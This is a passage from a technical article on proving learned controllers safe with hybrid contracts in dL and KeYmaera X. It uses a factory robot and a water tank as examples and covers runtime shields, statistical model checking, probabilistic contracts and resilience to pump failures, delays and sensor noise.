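v_r = 0   ∨   dist(p_r, p_a) > θ
```

In other words, whenever the robot is moving, it is more than θ away from the opponent.

Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber (2023) chose a theorem prover, although an automatic tool would save the engineer the trouble of finding such an invariant. In a short summary of their work, they explain that automatic methods such as model checking, which searches through the states a system can reach, scale badly when discrete and continuous behaviour are intertwined. An invariant makes this search unnecessary.

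### Which collisions the proof excludes

The last formula excludes every collision in which the robot is moving, but not one in which an opponent drives into a stopped robot. In the example, the robot may come to rest little more than 0.5 m from an opponent, which can cover that distance in about half a second. The robot can't then move away, because the contract allows only a stop at that range.

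These collisions can be ruled out only if the opponents also satisfy contracts. The 2021 files from the University of Münster include proofs of two contracts for the opponent: it doesn't collide with the robot, and it stays below its maximum velocity. Another component checks evasive moves. The property labeled overall collision freedom in the files therefore applies to a factory in which both the robot and its opponents satisfy their contracts.

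That assumption is reasonable if the opponents are other robots whose software the engineers can verify, but much less so for a forklift driven by a person. The engineers can still rely on the formula for the moving robot if the forklift never exceeds V. If V is 1 m/s and the forklift moves at 3 m/s, a robot that starts 2 m away and drives towards it at 1.9 m/s hits it before the next sample, even though the agent has kept to its contract.

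The contracts in the files concern the robot and its opponents, so they don't cover walls, shelves or collisions between two opponents. As with the car, the safety property doesn't require the robot to reach its goals, so whether it does depends on the agent's training.

### Proving the parts separately

The opponent's contracts are an example of a technique that the group developed for ordinary Simulink models. Liebrenz, Herber and Glesner divide a large model into components that they call services, usually the subsystems that the designer has already drawn. The engineer writes a hybrid contract for each service, translates the service on its own and proves in KeYmaera X that it fulfils the contract:

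```
assumption  →  [service]  guarantee
```

In the system proof, a line then replaces the service's internals. It gives the service's outputs arbitrary values and tests the guarantee, just like the line for the opponent in the robot's program. This replacement is sound because it allows everything the real service can do, and usually more. If the system is safe with the replacement, it is also safe with the service, as long as the rest of the system fulfils the service's assumption.

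Engineers can repeat this at several levels, because a verified system can become a service in a larger one. They can also reuse a service in another design without proving its contract again. A model can be divided finely. In the University of Münster's infusion pump example, the drug tank, pump, power source and controller have separate contracts, and the component that models the drug in the patient's blood has five.

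A temperature-control example also suggests why this is worth the effort. For the temperature-control service, the group lists proofs that the temperature stays in range and that the heating doesn't switch too rapidly. For the complete system as a single model, it lists only the temperature-range proof. The second proof could be missing for many reasons, so its absence is weak evidence, but it fits the group's claim that undivided models are hard to verify.

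To go from two opponents to six in the factory, the group proved the robot's contract separately for each opponent. Seven vehicles on a plane have 14 position coordinates, but a proof about the robot and one opponent needs only four. Each additional variable makes the arithmetic in these proofs take much more computation. The proofs in the files all follow the same pattern, so most of the additional work is repetition.

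### The agent has no proof of its own

The agent is the exception to this scheme because nobody has proved that it fulfils its contract. The system proof still uses that contract, just as it uses the opponent's.

Adelt and colleagues close this gap with a monitor that software derives automatically from the contract. ModelPlex has to extract its arithmetic from a program full of choices and differential equations, but the robot's contract is already an arithmetic formula about a distance and a velocity. If the monitor acts as a shield with stopping as its fallback, it amounts to this:

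```
v_r := the agent's proposal;
if ( not contract(d, v_r) )  { v_r := 0 }
```

After these two lines run, the contract holds whatever the agent proposed, because stopping always satisfies it. This gives a very short proof for the agent and the monitor together, although there is none for the agent alone.

Engineers can retrain the agent, or replace it with a few lines of handwritten code, without proving the system safe again. The proof would apply even if training went badly, though the robot might spend much of its time standing still.

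Other changes require new proofs. If the engineers replace the sensor, they have to prove that the new one meets its contract, but they can keep the system proof if the contract stays the same. If they loosen the agent's contract, they have to repeat the system proof. If they let the agent decide every second instead of every half second, they also have to change T_S in the monitor. At a distance of 2 m, a monitor that still used 0.5 s would permit almost 2 m/s, but the contract for a full second permits less than 0.5 m/s.

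### What the contract costs the robot

The formula above uses only the robot's speed, so its worst-case calculation always assumes a head-on approach, even when the robot is moving away from the opponent. If an opponent is 1 m behind the robot and the floor ahead is free, driving away at 2 m/s would widen the gap even if the opponent followed at top speed, but the monitor would still stop the robot.

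A more precise contract could account for the direction and check the distance at every moment along the robot's intended path. The agent would then have more safe actions, but the monitor would need the opponent's position instead of just its distance, and the proof would involve more complicated arithmetic. Herber and colleagues describe this trade-off as an open challenge: a contract should be simple enough for verification to scale, yet precise enough that it doesn't restrict the agent too much.

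Even a precise contract would cover the worst case at every sample. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems*, Blohm, Herber and Remke (2024) criticize such abstractions for discarding all information about how likely an event is, which makes the results imprecise and overly pessimistic. The contract makes the robot slow down near opponents just as much if they turn towards it once a week as if they do so every minute. Blohm et al. want to combine contracts with statistical analysis, but note that there is no established way to put probabilities into a contract.

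The worst case is the right basis for preventing collisions, because a good average over many encounters still allows the robot to hit someone, and the designer rarely knows the probabilities. Statistics are more useful for deciding whether the robot remains fast enough to be worth having, which the collision proof does not cover.

### Can engineers trust the translation?

KeYmaera X proves a theorem about the hybrid program, but the engineers simulate the Simulink model. The theorem applies to the model only if the two behave alike, which is hard to establish because MathWorks describes Simulink's behaviour informally, in its documentation. A translator's developers have to read that documentation and decide what each block means in dL.

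Even a small detail, such as a Unit Delay block, can matter here. This Simulink block outputs the value it received one sample earlier, so if the designer puts one between the robot's sensor and its agent, the agent reads an old distance. At the speeds in the example, the gap can shrink by 1.5 m in half a second, so a reading of 2 m could mean the opponent is only 0.5 m away. If the translator left out the delay, KeYmaera X would correctly prove the translated program safe, but the robot in the simulation would drive into its opponent.

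Translators also have to work out when each block runs. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *A denotational semantics of Simulink with higher-order UTP*, explain that many blocks inherit their sample time from the blocks around them. If a block's inputs arrive every 2 and every 3 seconds, Simulink runs the block every second, the greatest common divisor of the two intervals.

To prove a translation correct, Xu and colleagues mathematically define the behaviour of Simulink diagrams and of the target language, then compare the two definitions. Their own translator produces programs in a different notation from dL, but they say their approach could also apply to the dL translation. Their example has only four blocks: two integrators and two blocks that add one to a signal, one running every 2 time units and the other every 3. Even here the match isn't exact, because the translated program has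 an additional clock and can end only after a whole number of time units, whereas the diagram can end at any time. They therefore prove that the signals agree whenever the duration is a whole number. They leave a general proof for the translation algorithm to future work.

Such a proof would still compare the program with a mathematical description of Simulink, not with Simulink itself. dL calculates with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds. If a program adds ten steps of 0.1 s in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, it gets 0.9999999999999999, so a test for c ≥ 1 that succeeds in the proof fails in the program. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) notes that several earlier translations of Simulink were never checked bit for bit against its actual arithmetic. It tests tools this way, but so far only with ten basic block types.

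By comparison, engineers have to take less on trust with the prover. According to *HHLPy* (2022), which presents a competing verification tool, KeYmaera X can produce proofs that two other theorem provers, Isabelle and Coq, can check independently. KeYmaera X does rely on external software for arithmetic, and the Münster group used Mathematica for most of the factory proofs and Z3 for the rest. An error in the translation is still the greater worry, because a second check of the proof would use the same wrong program and couldn't reveal the error.

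Engineers can reduce this risk by reading the translated program, which for the robot is short enough to compare with the Simulink model line by line. They can also compare the program with recorded behaviour, as Ishii (2026) did in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars whose controller is handwritten software. Ishii adapted an existing dL model of a ground robot by hand and replaced the details of the controller with conditions on steering and acceleration, much as the contract replaces the agent. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that this model is safe and that the vehicle can reach its target. The collision proof for the factory robot doesn't cover reaching a target.

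A script then checked whether signals recorded in two simulators satisfied the conditions. In these recordings, the software reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The script doesn't correct commands, and its result applies only to the recorded drives. But it tests the real controller software against the verified model, so it can expose a mistake in the model that a correct proof would not reveal.

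## A water tank where safe actions are chosen at each sample time

The factory robot can always stop to stay safe, and it loses only time by doing so. The Münster group also applied hybrid contracts to a water distribution system, where stopping does more harm. The system is modelled on one that MathWorks uses to demonstrate its reinforcement learning software. Pumps fill a reservoir from which consumers draw water. The reservoir must never run too low, but keeping water in it by cutting off all consumers would defeat its purpose.

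At each sample, the agent sets the inflow i by running more or fewer pumps, and it sets a supply limit s. Consumers draw what they want up to that limit. If they draw water at rate d, the water level h changes at the rate i − d. The formulas are simplest when i, s and d are all in metres of water level per hour, because the area of the reservoir then drops out.

### The threshold pattern

The level has to stay at or above a minimum, h_min. The agent's contract for this is

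```
h + (i − s)·T_S  ≥  h_min
```

The left side is the water level at the next sample in the worst case, where consumers draw the full amount s for the whole interval. The contract permits an action only if this level is still high enough.

This contract comes from a template called the threshold pattern. The group published it in 2022 along with other contract patterns, because the same verification problems kept recurring in systems with learned controllers. The threshold pattern applies whenever some quantity x has to stay on one side of a threshold θ. An engineer works out how far the environment could push x in the wrong direction before the next sample, given the current state and the agent's action. The contract then requires x to be on the right side of θ even after that push. In simplified notation, with wcr for the change that the worst-case reaction causes, this is

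```
x + wcr(state, action, T_S)  ~  θ       (~ is one of <, ≤, =, ≥, >)
```

Each pattern also comes with guidance for deriving an invariant, so the engineer doesn't have to start the proof from nothing. The robot's contract has the same form, as does a contract that keeps the tank from overflowing:

| Requirement | Worst-case reaction | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Level stays at or above h_min | Consumers draw all that the limit allows | h + (i − s)·T_S ≥ h_min |
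| Level stays at or below h_max | Nobody draws any water | h + i·T_S ≤ h_max |
| Moving robot stays more than θ from an opponent | The opponent heads straight for it at top speed | d − (\|v_r\| + V)·T_S > θ |

In the last row, d is the robot's distance from the opponent. A tank that must neither run low nor overflow needs both of the first two contracts. The University of Münster's proof files include range proofs of this kind for a water tank and a temperature control, and a threshold proof for an adaptive cruise control. They also include a proof for an energy control system with a battery, whose charge plays much the same role as the water level.

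The pattern leaves the hardest part, identifying the worst case correctly, to the engineer. For example, an engineer might mistakenly reuse full demand as the worst case for overflow. If the level is 2.0 m, the maximum is 2.5 m, the supply limit is 0.5 m/h and the sample time is an hour, the contract would permit an inflow of 0.9 m/h, because at full demand the level would be only 2.4 m after an hour. If nobody drew water, the level would reach 2.5 m well before the hour was over.

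The tank's agent can limit its own worst case by choosing s, whereas the robot can't limit how fast an opponent drives. This advantage depends on the valve holding consumers to the limit.

### One enforcement step

The numbers in this example are invented. The level is 2.0 m, the minimum is 1.8 m, and the agent decides once an hour. The pumps can deliver up to 0.3 m/h. One step then goes as follows:

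1. The monitor reads the level, h = 2.0.
2. The agent proposes an inflow of 0.1 m/h and a supply limit of 0.5 m/h.
3. The monitor evaluates the contract: 2.0 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 1 = 1.6. This is below 1.8, so the monitor rejects the proposal.
4. The monitor applies a safe action instead, for example the same inflow with a limit of 0.3 m/h. The contract now gives exactly 1.8.
5. The pumps and the valve keep these settings for an hour, and then the step starts again.

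The rejected action could have left 1.6 m in the tank, but it might have done no harm. If consumers had drawn only 0.2 m/h, the level would have ended at 1.9 m. The monitor rejects the action anyway because the demand isn't known in advance.

Solving the contract for s shows how much supply the agent may offer:

```
s  ≤  i + (h − h_min)/T_S
```

Consumers may draw water at the inflow rate plus the rate that would use up the reserve above the minimum level in one sample time. If the agent decided every half hour instead of every hour, the same 0.2 m reserve would allow an extra 0.4 m/h instead of 0.2 m/h, and the original proposal would pass.

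The contract doesn't determine which safe action should replace a rejected one. These are some of the options in the example:

| Substitute | Inflow | Supply limit | Lowest possible level after an hour | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 m | Consumers may go short |
| Run the pumps harder | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 m | More energy |
| Take the nearest safe pair | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 m | Some of both |
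| Close the outlet | 0.1 | 0 | 2.1 m | No water for an hour |

All four pairs can be proved safe, but they are not equally good for the people who need the water. Projection would choose the nearest pair, treating a change in pumping as just as bad as an equal change in supply. A water company would probably disagree, so it would have to weight the two differently.

Masking avoids having to choose a substitute. If the agent has four possible inflows (0 to 0.3 m/h in steps of 0.1) and six possible limits (0 to 0.5 in the same steps), the monitor can test all 24 pairs before the agent decides and offer only those that pass. Eighteen pairs pass at 2.0 m and 14 at 1.9 m. At the minimum level, the 10 pairs whose limit is no higher than the inflow still pass.

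### Why the end of the hour is enough here

The monitor calculates only the level at the end of the hour, but the requirement applies throughout. For the tank, this makes no difference. After a time τ, consumers can have drawn at most s·τ, so the level is at least

```
h + (i − s)·τ
```

This lower bound is linear in τ, so it is lowest at either the start or the end of the hour. At the start it equals the current level, which is at least h_min because the invariant includes h ≥ h_min. At the end it equals the left side of the contract. If that value is also at least h_min, the water level stays at or above h_min for the whole hour, however often consumers open and close their taps.

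This changes if the flows don't respond at once. Suppose the pumps take half an hour to start, while the outlet opens immediately. From 2.0 m, the agent chooses a supply limit of 0.5 m/h, and this time the pumps can deliver 0.8 m/h once they run. Under full demand, the level falls to 1.75 m in the first half hour and recovers to 1.90 m by the end. The final level is acceptable, so checking only that level would miss the part of the hour when the tank was below its minimum.

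Checking only the end of the interval can also miss a collision. A robot that drives straight through an obstacle half a metre ahead can end up half a metre past it, at the same distance as before. The robot's contract avoids this by assuming that the distance shrinks at the highest possible rate for the whole interval, so the assumed distance again follows a straight line and is lowest at the end. In other systems, the engineer may have to calculate the lowest value within the interval and use it in the contract. The dL proof would expose an end-of-interval check that was too weak, because it covers every moment at which the continuous motion could stop.

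### A safe action in every reachable state

The monitor can enforce a contract only if at least one action satisfies it. The tank always has such an action. With s = 0, nobody can draw water, so the level can't fall, and any inflow satisfies the contract as long as the level is at or above the minimum when the agent decides. If the tank also has a maximum level, setting both i and s to zero keeps the level where it is.

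Adding a reasonable requirement can easily destroy this property. Suppose the water company promises that the supply limit will never fall below 0.4 m/h, and an engineer adds this to the contract. The pumps still deliver at most 0.3 m/h. If the level starts at 2.0 m and consumers draw 0.4 m/h, it drops to 1.9 m after one hour and 1.8 m after two. At the third decision, even the best action the promise permits could lead to 1.7 m, so no action passes.

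KeYmaera X would nevertheless accept a proof that this tank never falls below its minimum. As for the robot, a line of the hybrid program represents the agent:

```
i := *;  s := *;  ?contract(h, i, s)
```

Runs that fail the test drop out, so all remaining runs end before the decision at which no action passes, while the water level is still high enough. The safety formula is true, but only vacuously from that point on, because no runs remain.

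When the third hour begins, the monitor has no safe action available, but the real tank's pumps and valve must still be in some position. If consumers keep drawing 0.4 m/h, the level falls below the minimum even though the proof contains no mistake.

A successful safety proof therefore doesn't show on its own that a contract is usable. The engineer needs a second result, which says that a safe action exists whenever the invariant holds:

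```
h ≥ h_min  →  ⟨ i := *;  s := *;  ?contract(h, i, s) ⟩ true
```

The angle brackets mean that at least one run passes the test. For the original tank, the proof takes one line, because choosing i = 0 and s = 0 reduces the contract to h ≥ h_min. With the promise of 0.4 m/h, the formula is false at 1.8 m, so trying to prove it would reveal the problem before anyone built the system. The company could then buy pumps that deliver 0.4 m/h, or promise less when the tank is low.

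In some systems, a safe action exists only if the agent acts early. If the outlet valve takes half an hour to close from an outflow of 0.5 m/h and the pumps are off, the water level can fall another 0.125 m while the valve closes. No action can then keep the tank safe if it is exactly at its minimum level with the valve open. The tank's invariant therefore has to include a reserve, just as the car's includes a braking distance.

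A similar error can occur in the differential equation. *Modeling and Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems with Hybrid Active Objects* (2019) gives the example of a draining tank whose equation applies only while the level is at least zero. That condition is harmless because the level of a real tank cannot be negative. But if an engineer wrote h ≥ h_min there instead, time in the model would stop just before each violation, and the proof would again succeed without showing anything about the real tank.

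### Learning a schedule inside the safe set

The contract permits the agent to close the outlet every hour forever. Which safe actions are good depends on factors the contract omits, such as how much water people usually want and how often pumps break down. The Münster group studied this question with Mathis Niehage and Anne Remke, who work on the statistical analysis of hybrid systems.

Their studies use a learning method that *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems* (Niehage, Hartmanns and Remke, 2021) introduced for systems with random events. The method looks for a schedule, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes a given property as likely as possible. For the tank, the property could be that consumers get all the water they want for a week. The method first uses Q-learning, the table-based algorithm from the cruise-control experiment, to find a good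 schedule. It then fixes that schedule and estimates how likely it is to satisfy the property.

Q-learning needs a finite table, but a water level can be any real number. Niehage and colleagues therefore give the learner a rounded state while the simulator continues to calculate the exact one. This rounding reduces the learner's performance somewhat. A monitor, if there is one, should use the exact level, because rounding to the nearest value there would break the guarantee. For example, suppose the tank is at 1.96 m and the learner's table treats this as 2.0 m. An inflow of 0.1 m/h with a limit of 0.3 m/h looks acceptable at 2.0 m, but from 1.96 m it could lead to 1.76 m.

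The method quickly found schedules that were close to optimal in two case studies, one of which was compared with existing analytical techniques for a linear model. Niehage and colleagues also calculated prophetic schedules, which can use knowledge of future random events, such as a pump failure. Real operators don't have this knowledge, but prophetic schedules give a limit on what any real schedule could achieve.

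In 2022, the group combined this kind of learning with a verified contract for the water distribution system. The proof determined which actions were safe, and the learner looked for the best schedule among them. The agent had to supply as much water as possible on a limited energy budget. It learned two sensible policies that were not written into the contract. It reduced the inflow when demand was low, for instance by switching off pumps, and lowered the supply limit when pump failures made this necessary.

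Adelt, Bruch and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking*, then showed how to do this for a system modelled in Simulink. Their design has three parts:

1. They add random failures and repairs to the Simulink model.
2. For the proof, a hybrid contract replaces these random events. It allows everything that the failure model could do, without saying how likely any of it is.
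3. The learner trains on the model with random failures, and the verified contract acts as a shield that leaves it only safe actions.

The second part connects the proof to the simulation. A simulator might draw the time of the next pump failure from a distribution with an average of 1,000 hours. In the hybrid program, the failure can come at any moment the contract allows, so every failure that the simulator produces is already among the cases in the proof. The safety result doesn't change if the true average turns out to be 200 hours. (The contracts for pump failures need additional conditions, which the next section explains.)

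Both studies concern one simulated water system. They show that a learner can find a useful schedule inside a verified safe set, but proof and learning would both be much harder for a city's network with dozens of reservoirs.

### What statistical model checking adds

Statistical model checking estimates a schedule's performance by running many random simulations, counting how many satisfy the property, and calculating a confidence interval for the true probability. If 950 of 1,000 simulated weeks pass without a shortage, the estimate is 95 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 93.5 to 96.2 per cent. Four times as many simulations would roughly halve the interval's width. The number of simulations needed for a given precision doesn't depend on how complicated the system is, although each simulation of a more complicated system may take longer.

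The second stage must use new simulations. A learner that tries many schedules and keeps the one with the best score tends to pick one that was also lucky, so the schedule's training score is too optimistic. The confidence interval applies only to the schedule the learner found, and a better one may exist.

Statistical model checking works well for questions like how often consumers go short, where an answer of 95 per cent is useful and an error of a percentage point matters little. Like any form of testing, it is poorly suited to rare disasters. The simulations also have a fixed length, while the invariant covers any number of hours. It therefore makes sense to prove the safety requirement and estimate performance statistically.

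The proof assumes that the level follows its differential equation, that the valve enforces the supply limit and that the monitor runs on time. It assumes nothing about how much water people usually want. The performance estimate relies on the same assumptions and also needs a realistic distribution of demand and failures. In a heatwave, the share of weeks without a shortage might fall from 95 per cent to 60 per cent, but the level would still not drop below its minimum. If the valve let through more than s, neither result would hold.

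The safety proof still holds after retraining, as it does for the robot, but a new schedule needs new simulations because it could perform better or worse.

### Contracts with probabilities

The division between proof and statistics is a problem for large systems. Engineers can prove contracts for the parts of a system separately and then combine them, but the simulations have to cover the whole system at once. Blohm and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty in their 2024 paper, since quantitative methods typically offer no way to reason about one module at a time. Contracts that include probabilities could help. For example, the pump's contract might guarantee at least a 99 per cent probability of delivering the chosen inflow in any given hour.

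Probabilistic contracts are much harder to combine than ordinary ones. If the valve also meets its contract with a probability of 99 per cent, both contracts hold with a probability of at least 98 per cent. The exact figure depends on whether the components tend to fail together, as they would in a power cut. Long running times are a greater problem. An invariant can hold forever because each step is certain to preserve it. But a pump that meets its contract in 99 per cent of hours, with each hour independent of the others, has only a 79 per cent chance of getting through a day without a breach, and almost no chance of getting through a year. A probabilistic contract therefore has to specify either the period it covers or how the system recovers after a failure.

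In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, Hampus and Nyberg develop a general theory that allows continuous time and states, with rules for proving that the components' contracts together imply the system's contract. They illustrate the rules with an automatic emergency brake. *ScenicProver* (2025) criticizes earlier work on probabilistic contracts for focusing on abstract theory. Its framework also includes methods for checking contracts on systems with learned components and heuristics for combining them.

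*CUBICS* (2026) ties a machine-learning component's guarantees to the situations in which it operates, such as daylight, rain or fog for a camera system. Each guarantee is an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that separates how likely a claim is from how much evidence supports it. Observations from real use can update the guarantees. This approach would suit a water company with ten years of data on summer demand but only two droughts on record. In principle, one component's guarantees can serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions, but *CUBICS* evaluates only individual components and leaves combining them to future work.

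In *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025), Blohm, Schulz and colleagues in Münster translate Simulink models into stochastic hybrid automata, which combine differential equations with random events. The translation gives a model an exact mathematical meaning for statistical analysis, much as Simulink2dL does for proofs. According to the University of Münster, the tools that can analyse the result include RealySt, which calculates the probability of reaching a given state, and statistical model checkers such as modes. An engineer could then derive both the safety proof and the performance estimate from one Simulink model, though the two translators would have to give it the same meaning.

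The group's next project, SApPHIRe, is meant to bring the two sides together. It aims to verify hybrid systems part by part and with probabilities, and the German Research Foundation is funding it from 2026 to 2029. The University of Münster's *A Systematic Approach for Provably correct Hybrid systems* describes plans to develop models of uncertainty that work with both theorem provers and statistical tools, and to integrate learning components safely. It also proposes dividing a system's requirements into service levels that depend on the circumstances. A reservoir could then guarantee full supply under normal conditions and a reduced supply under worse ones, with a separate analysis for each level.

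## Contracts for pump failures, late execution and noisy sensors

The tank's contract protects the tank only if the pumps deliver the inflow that the agent chooses and the agent decides on time. The robot's contract also requires timely decisions, as well as an accurate distance sensor. Adelt, Mensing and Herber (2024), in *Reusable Patterns for Resilience in Autonomous Hybrid Systems*, drop these assumptions. They add failures, delays and measurement errors to the hybrid programs and adapt both contracts to them. Their proofs cover safety, how much water consumers still get while the pumps are down, and how soon full supply returns after a repair.

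### Adding disturbances to the program

Adelt, Mensing and Herber call the source of a disturbance a stressor. They provide four patterns for writing one in dL, each of which replaces a small piece of the original program:

| Pattern | Example | Original | With the stressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete noise | Robot's sensor | `d := dist(p_r, p_a)` | `η := *; ?η ≤ η_high; d := dist(p_r, p_a) + η` |
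| Continuous noise | Leaking tank | `h′ = i − demand` | `l := *; ?0 ≤ l ≤ l_high; h′ = i − demand − l` |
| Failure | Pumps | `i := chosen inflow` | `i := chosen inflow ∪ i := 0` |
| Delay | Agent | `if (c ≥ T_S) { decide }` | `t_Δ := *; ?0 ≤ t_Δ ≤ t_high; if (c ≥ T_S + t_Δ) { decide }` |

Discrete noise changes a value that the program assigns instantaneously, and continuous noise changes a rate. The robot also has continuous noise, called drift. If its wheels slip, its real velocity is the commanded velocity multiplied by an unknown factor.

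The failure pattern is a choice between a working component and a broken one. The program can repeat this choice at any moment, so the pumps can stop and restart any number of times within an hour.

With the delay pattern, the engineer also has to relax the condition on the differential equation from c ≤ T_S to c ≤ T_S + t_Δ. Otherwise time in the model would stop at T_S, and the proof would cover only agents that are never late.

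Like the earlier contracts, the patterns use no probabilities. The engineer only states how bad a disturbance can get.

All four patterns add behaviour to the model without removing any. The range for added noise has to include 0, the range for a factor has to include 1, a delay can be zero, and pumps that may fail can also keep working. Every run of the original program is therefore still a run of the new one, so a safety proof for the new program also covers runs without failures, delays or noise.

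An engineer could break this rule by assuming a leak rate of 0.1 to 0.2 m/h. KeYmaera X might then accept a proof that the tank never overflows, because the modeled leak always drains the excess. A watertight tank with the same pumps could still overflow.

The sensor pattern in the table sets only an upper bound on the noise. This is enough for safety because only a reading that is too long can make the robot collide with an opponent. A reading that is too short makes the robot slow down or stop.

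### One tank decision with failed pumps or a late agent

The old proof doesn't cover the added runs, so the contract must be stricter. In the previous section's invented example, the tank started at 2.0 m. With an inflow of 0.1 m/h and a supply limit of 0.3 m/h, the level after an hour was, in the worst case, exactly the minimum of 1.8 m.

Now suppose that the pumps fail right after the decision. Nothing flows in, while consumers may still draw the full 0.3 m/h:

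```
2.0 + (0 − 0.3) × 1  =  1.7
```

If the pumps work but the agent can be half an hour late, the same settings may stay in force for an hour and a half:

```
2.0 + (0.1 − 0.3) × 1.5  =  1.7
```

Either way, the monitor has to reject an action that it used to accept. The same arithmetic applies to the agent with four possible inflows and six possible supply limits, which make 24 pairs:

| Disturbance the contract allows for | Highest supply limit at an inflow of 0.1 m/h | Safe pairs out of 24 |
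|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 m/h | 18 |
| Agent up to half an hour late | 0.23 m/h | 14 |
| Leak of up to 0.1 m/h | 0.2 m/h | 14 |
| Pump failure | 0.2 m/h | 12 |
| Pump failure and agent up to half an hour late | 0.13 m/h | 8 |

Allowing for pump failures removes many pairs. In the undisturbed tank, the agent could raise the supply limit by running the pumps harder. If the pumps may fail, the limit is 0.2 m/h whatever inflow the agent chooses, because only water already in the tank counts towards it.

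A leak also affects the fallback action. With the outlet closed and the pumps off, a leaking tank at its minimum level still loses water, so the fallback must pump enough to replace the lost water. If the pumps can fail at the same time, no action can keep the level from falling below the minimum.

Adelt, Mensing and Herber give worst-case formulas for the tank when the agent runs late and when the tank leaks, but the tank properties they verify concern only pump failures. None of their verified programs combines two stressors, so an engineer who expects a power cut to both stop the pumps and slow the agent's computer needs a new contract and a new proof.

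### Full, degraded and no service

Keeping the water above a minimum level does not guarantee that consumers are supplied. Adelt, Mensing and Herber start from an informal definition by the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie, in which a resilient system keeps delivering a service that people can justifiably trust while circumstances change. They make this precise with service levels, each consisting of a range of actions and two thresholds, one that the system has to keep under low stress and a weaker one for high stress.

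For pump failures, low stress means that the pumps work and high stress means that they have failed. For delays, noise and leaks, low stress is a disturbance up to a small bound and high stress is one up to a larger bound. With invented numbers again, the tank's service levels could look like this:

| Service | Supply limit | Water level to keep while the pumps work | Water level to keep if they fail |
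|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3 m/h | 2.2 m | 1.9 m |
| Degraded | 0.1 m/h | 1.9 m | 1.8 m |
| None | 0 | 1.8 m | 1.8 m |

The contract for full service applies the threshold pattern twice:

```
s = 0.3   ∧   h + (i − 0.3)·T_S ≥ 2.2   ∧   h − 0.3·T_S ≥ 1.9
```

An action must leave the tank with enough water at the next decision for full service if the pumps work, and for degraded service if they fail. It has to pass both tests whether or not the pumps are running at that moment, so the monitor needs a reading of the water level but no signal from the pumps.

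The robot has two service levels. It either drives at any speed between a minimum and a maximum, or it stops. While driving, it keeps the evasion distance under low stress and a shorter stopping distance under high stress. The engineer now has to include the robot's braking distance in the stopping distance.

If the evasion distance is 0.5 m, the stopping distance is 0.2 m, and the other numbers are the same as in the earlier robot example, the undisturbed contract allows any speed below 2 m/s at a measured distance of 2 m. If the agent is usually at most 0.1 s late but can be 0.5 s late, the low-stress test allows speeds below 1.5 m/s and the high-stress test allows only speeds below 0.8 m/s. The lower limit, 0.8 m/s, applies at every decision. Sensor noise lowers the limit less, to 1.6 m/s, if errors are usually at most 0.1 m but can rarely reach 0.5 m.

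### Enforcing the highest feasible level

The tank's original contract allowed the agent to close the outlet every hour forever. Adelt, Mensing and Herber prevent this with a chain of if-else conditions in the part of the program that represents the agent:

```
if (c ≥ T_S) {
  c := 0;  i := *;  s := *;
  if      (some action satisfies Full)                 { ?Full(i, s) }
  else if (some action satisfies Degraded ∧ Recovery)  { ?Degraded(i, s) ∧ Recovery(i, s) }
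  else                                                 { ?None(i, s) ∧ Recovery(i, s) }
}
```

If any action satisfies the contract for full service, the agent must pick one that does. It may supply less water (degraded service) only when full service is infeasible, and no water only when degraded service is infeasible too.

The extra condition in the last two branches, called service recovery, makes the tank refill. It requires that the level rise by at least a chosen rate rr if the pumps work, even when consumers draw all they may. For the tank this comes down to i − s ≥ rr. With a recovery rate of 0.1 m/h, the agent has these options:

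| Water level at the decision | Service | Inflows the agent may choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m or more | Full | 0 to 0.3 m/h |
| 2.3 m | Full | 0.2 to 0.3 m/h |
| 2.2 m | Full | 0.3 m/h |
| 1.9 m to just under 2.2 m | Degraded | 0.2 to 0.3 m/h |
| 1.8 m to just under 1.9 m | None | 0.1 to 0.3 m/h |

The pumps limit how much faster the recovery can be. At a recovery rate of 0.25 m/h, degraded service would require an inflow of 0.35 m/h, which the pumps can't deliver, so the tank would go straight from full service to none.

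The if-else order also prevents the agent from saving water in advance. Suppose the tank is at 2.2 m and the agent has learned that a pump failure is likely. If the pumps fail at once and demand is high, an hour of full supply and an hour of degraded supply use up the reserve. Degraded supply from the start would have lasted four hours. The contract rules this out, even though it might be better for a hospital.

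### Why the tank recovers and the robot may not

If the pumps come back just as the agent makes a decision and the tank is at its minimum, the level rises by at least 0.1 m every hour. Degraded supply returns after an hour and full supply after four. The level can recover because the agent can both raise the inflow and lower the limit on what consumers draw.

The agent controls only the robot's velocity. In the worst case, the opponent approaches at top speed and the distance shrinks even if the robot stands still, so no action satisfies a recovery condition that requires the distance to grow. An opponent can park next to the robot and keep it stopped indefinitely, even when every sensor and computer works perfectly. Adelt, Mensing and Herber therefore guarantee recovery only for the tank.

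The tank's guarantee is also limited, because it requires the pumps to run long enough without interruption. Pumps that break down every two hours might never restore full supply, but the minimum level would still hold.

### Observer variables

A postcondition in dL refers to the state at the end of a run. A requirement such as "consumers still get some water if the pumps failed less than an hour ago" also refers to the past, so the program has to record what happened. Adelt, Mensing and Herber add observer variables for this purpose. For the pumps, the code looks roughly like this:

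```
f_old := f;
{ f := 0;  i := chosen inflow   ∪   f := 1;  i := 0 };
if (f > f_old) { t_fail := t;  h_fail := h;  s_fail := s };
if (f < f_old) { t_repair := t }
```

The variable f is 1 while the pumps are down. When it changes from 0 to 1, the program stores the time, the water level and the supply limit. When it changes back, the program stores the time of the repair.

These variables appear only in the property to be proved. The agent doesn't receive them and the differential equation doesn't contain them, so deleting them wouldn't change how the water level can evolve. A real tank needs no hardware for them.

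### The ten verified properties

Adelt, Mensing and Herber used KeYmaera X to prove ten properties, and they report the number of manual steps in each proof:

| System and stressor | Property | Manual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, pump failure | (a) For a set time after a failure that began at full service, at least degraded service continues | 95 |
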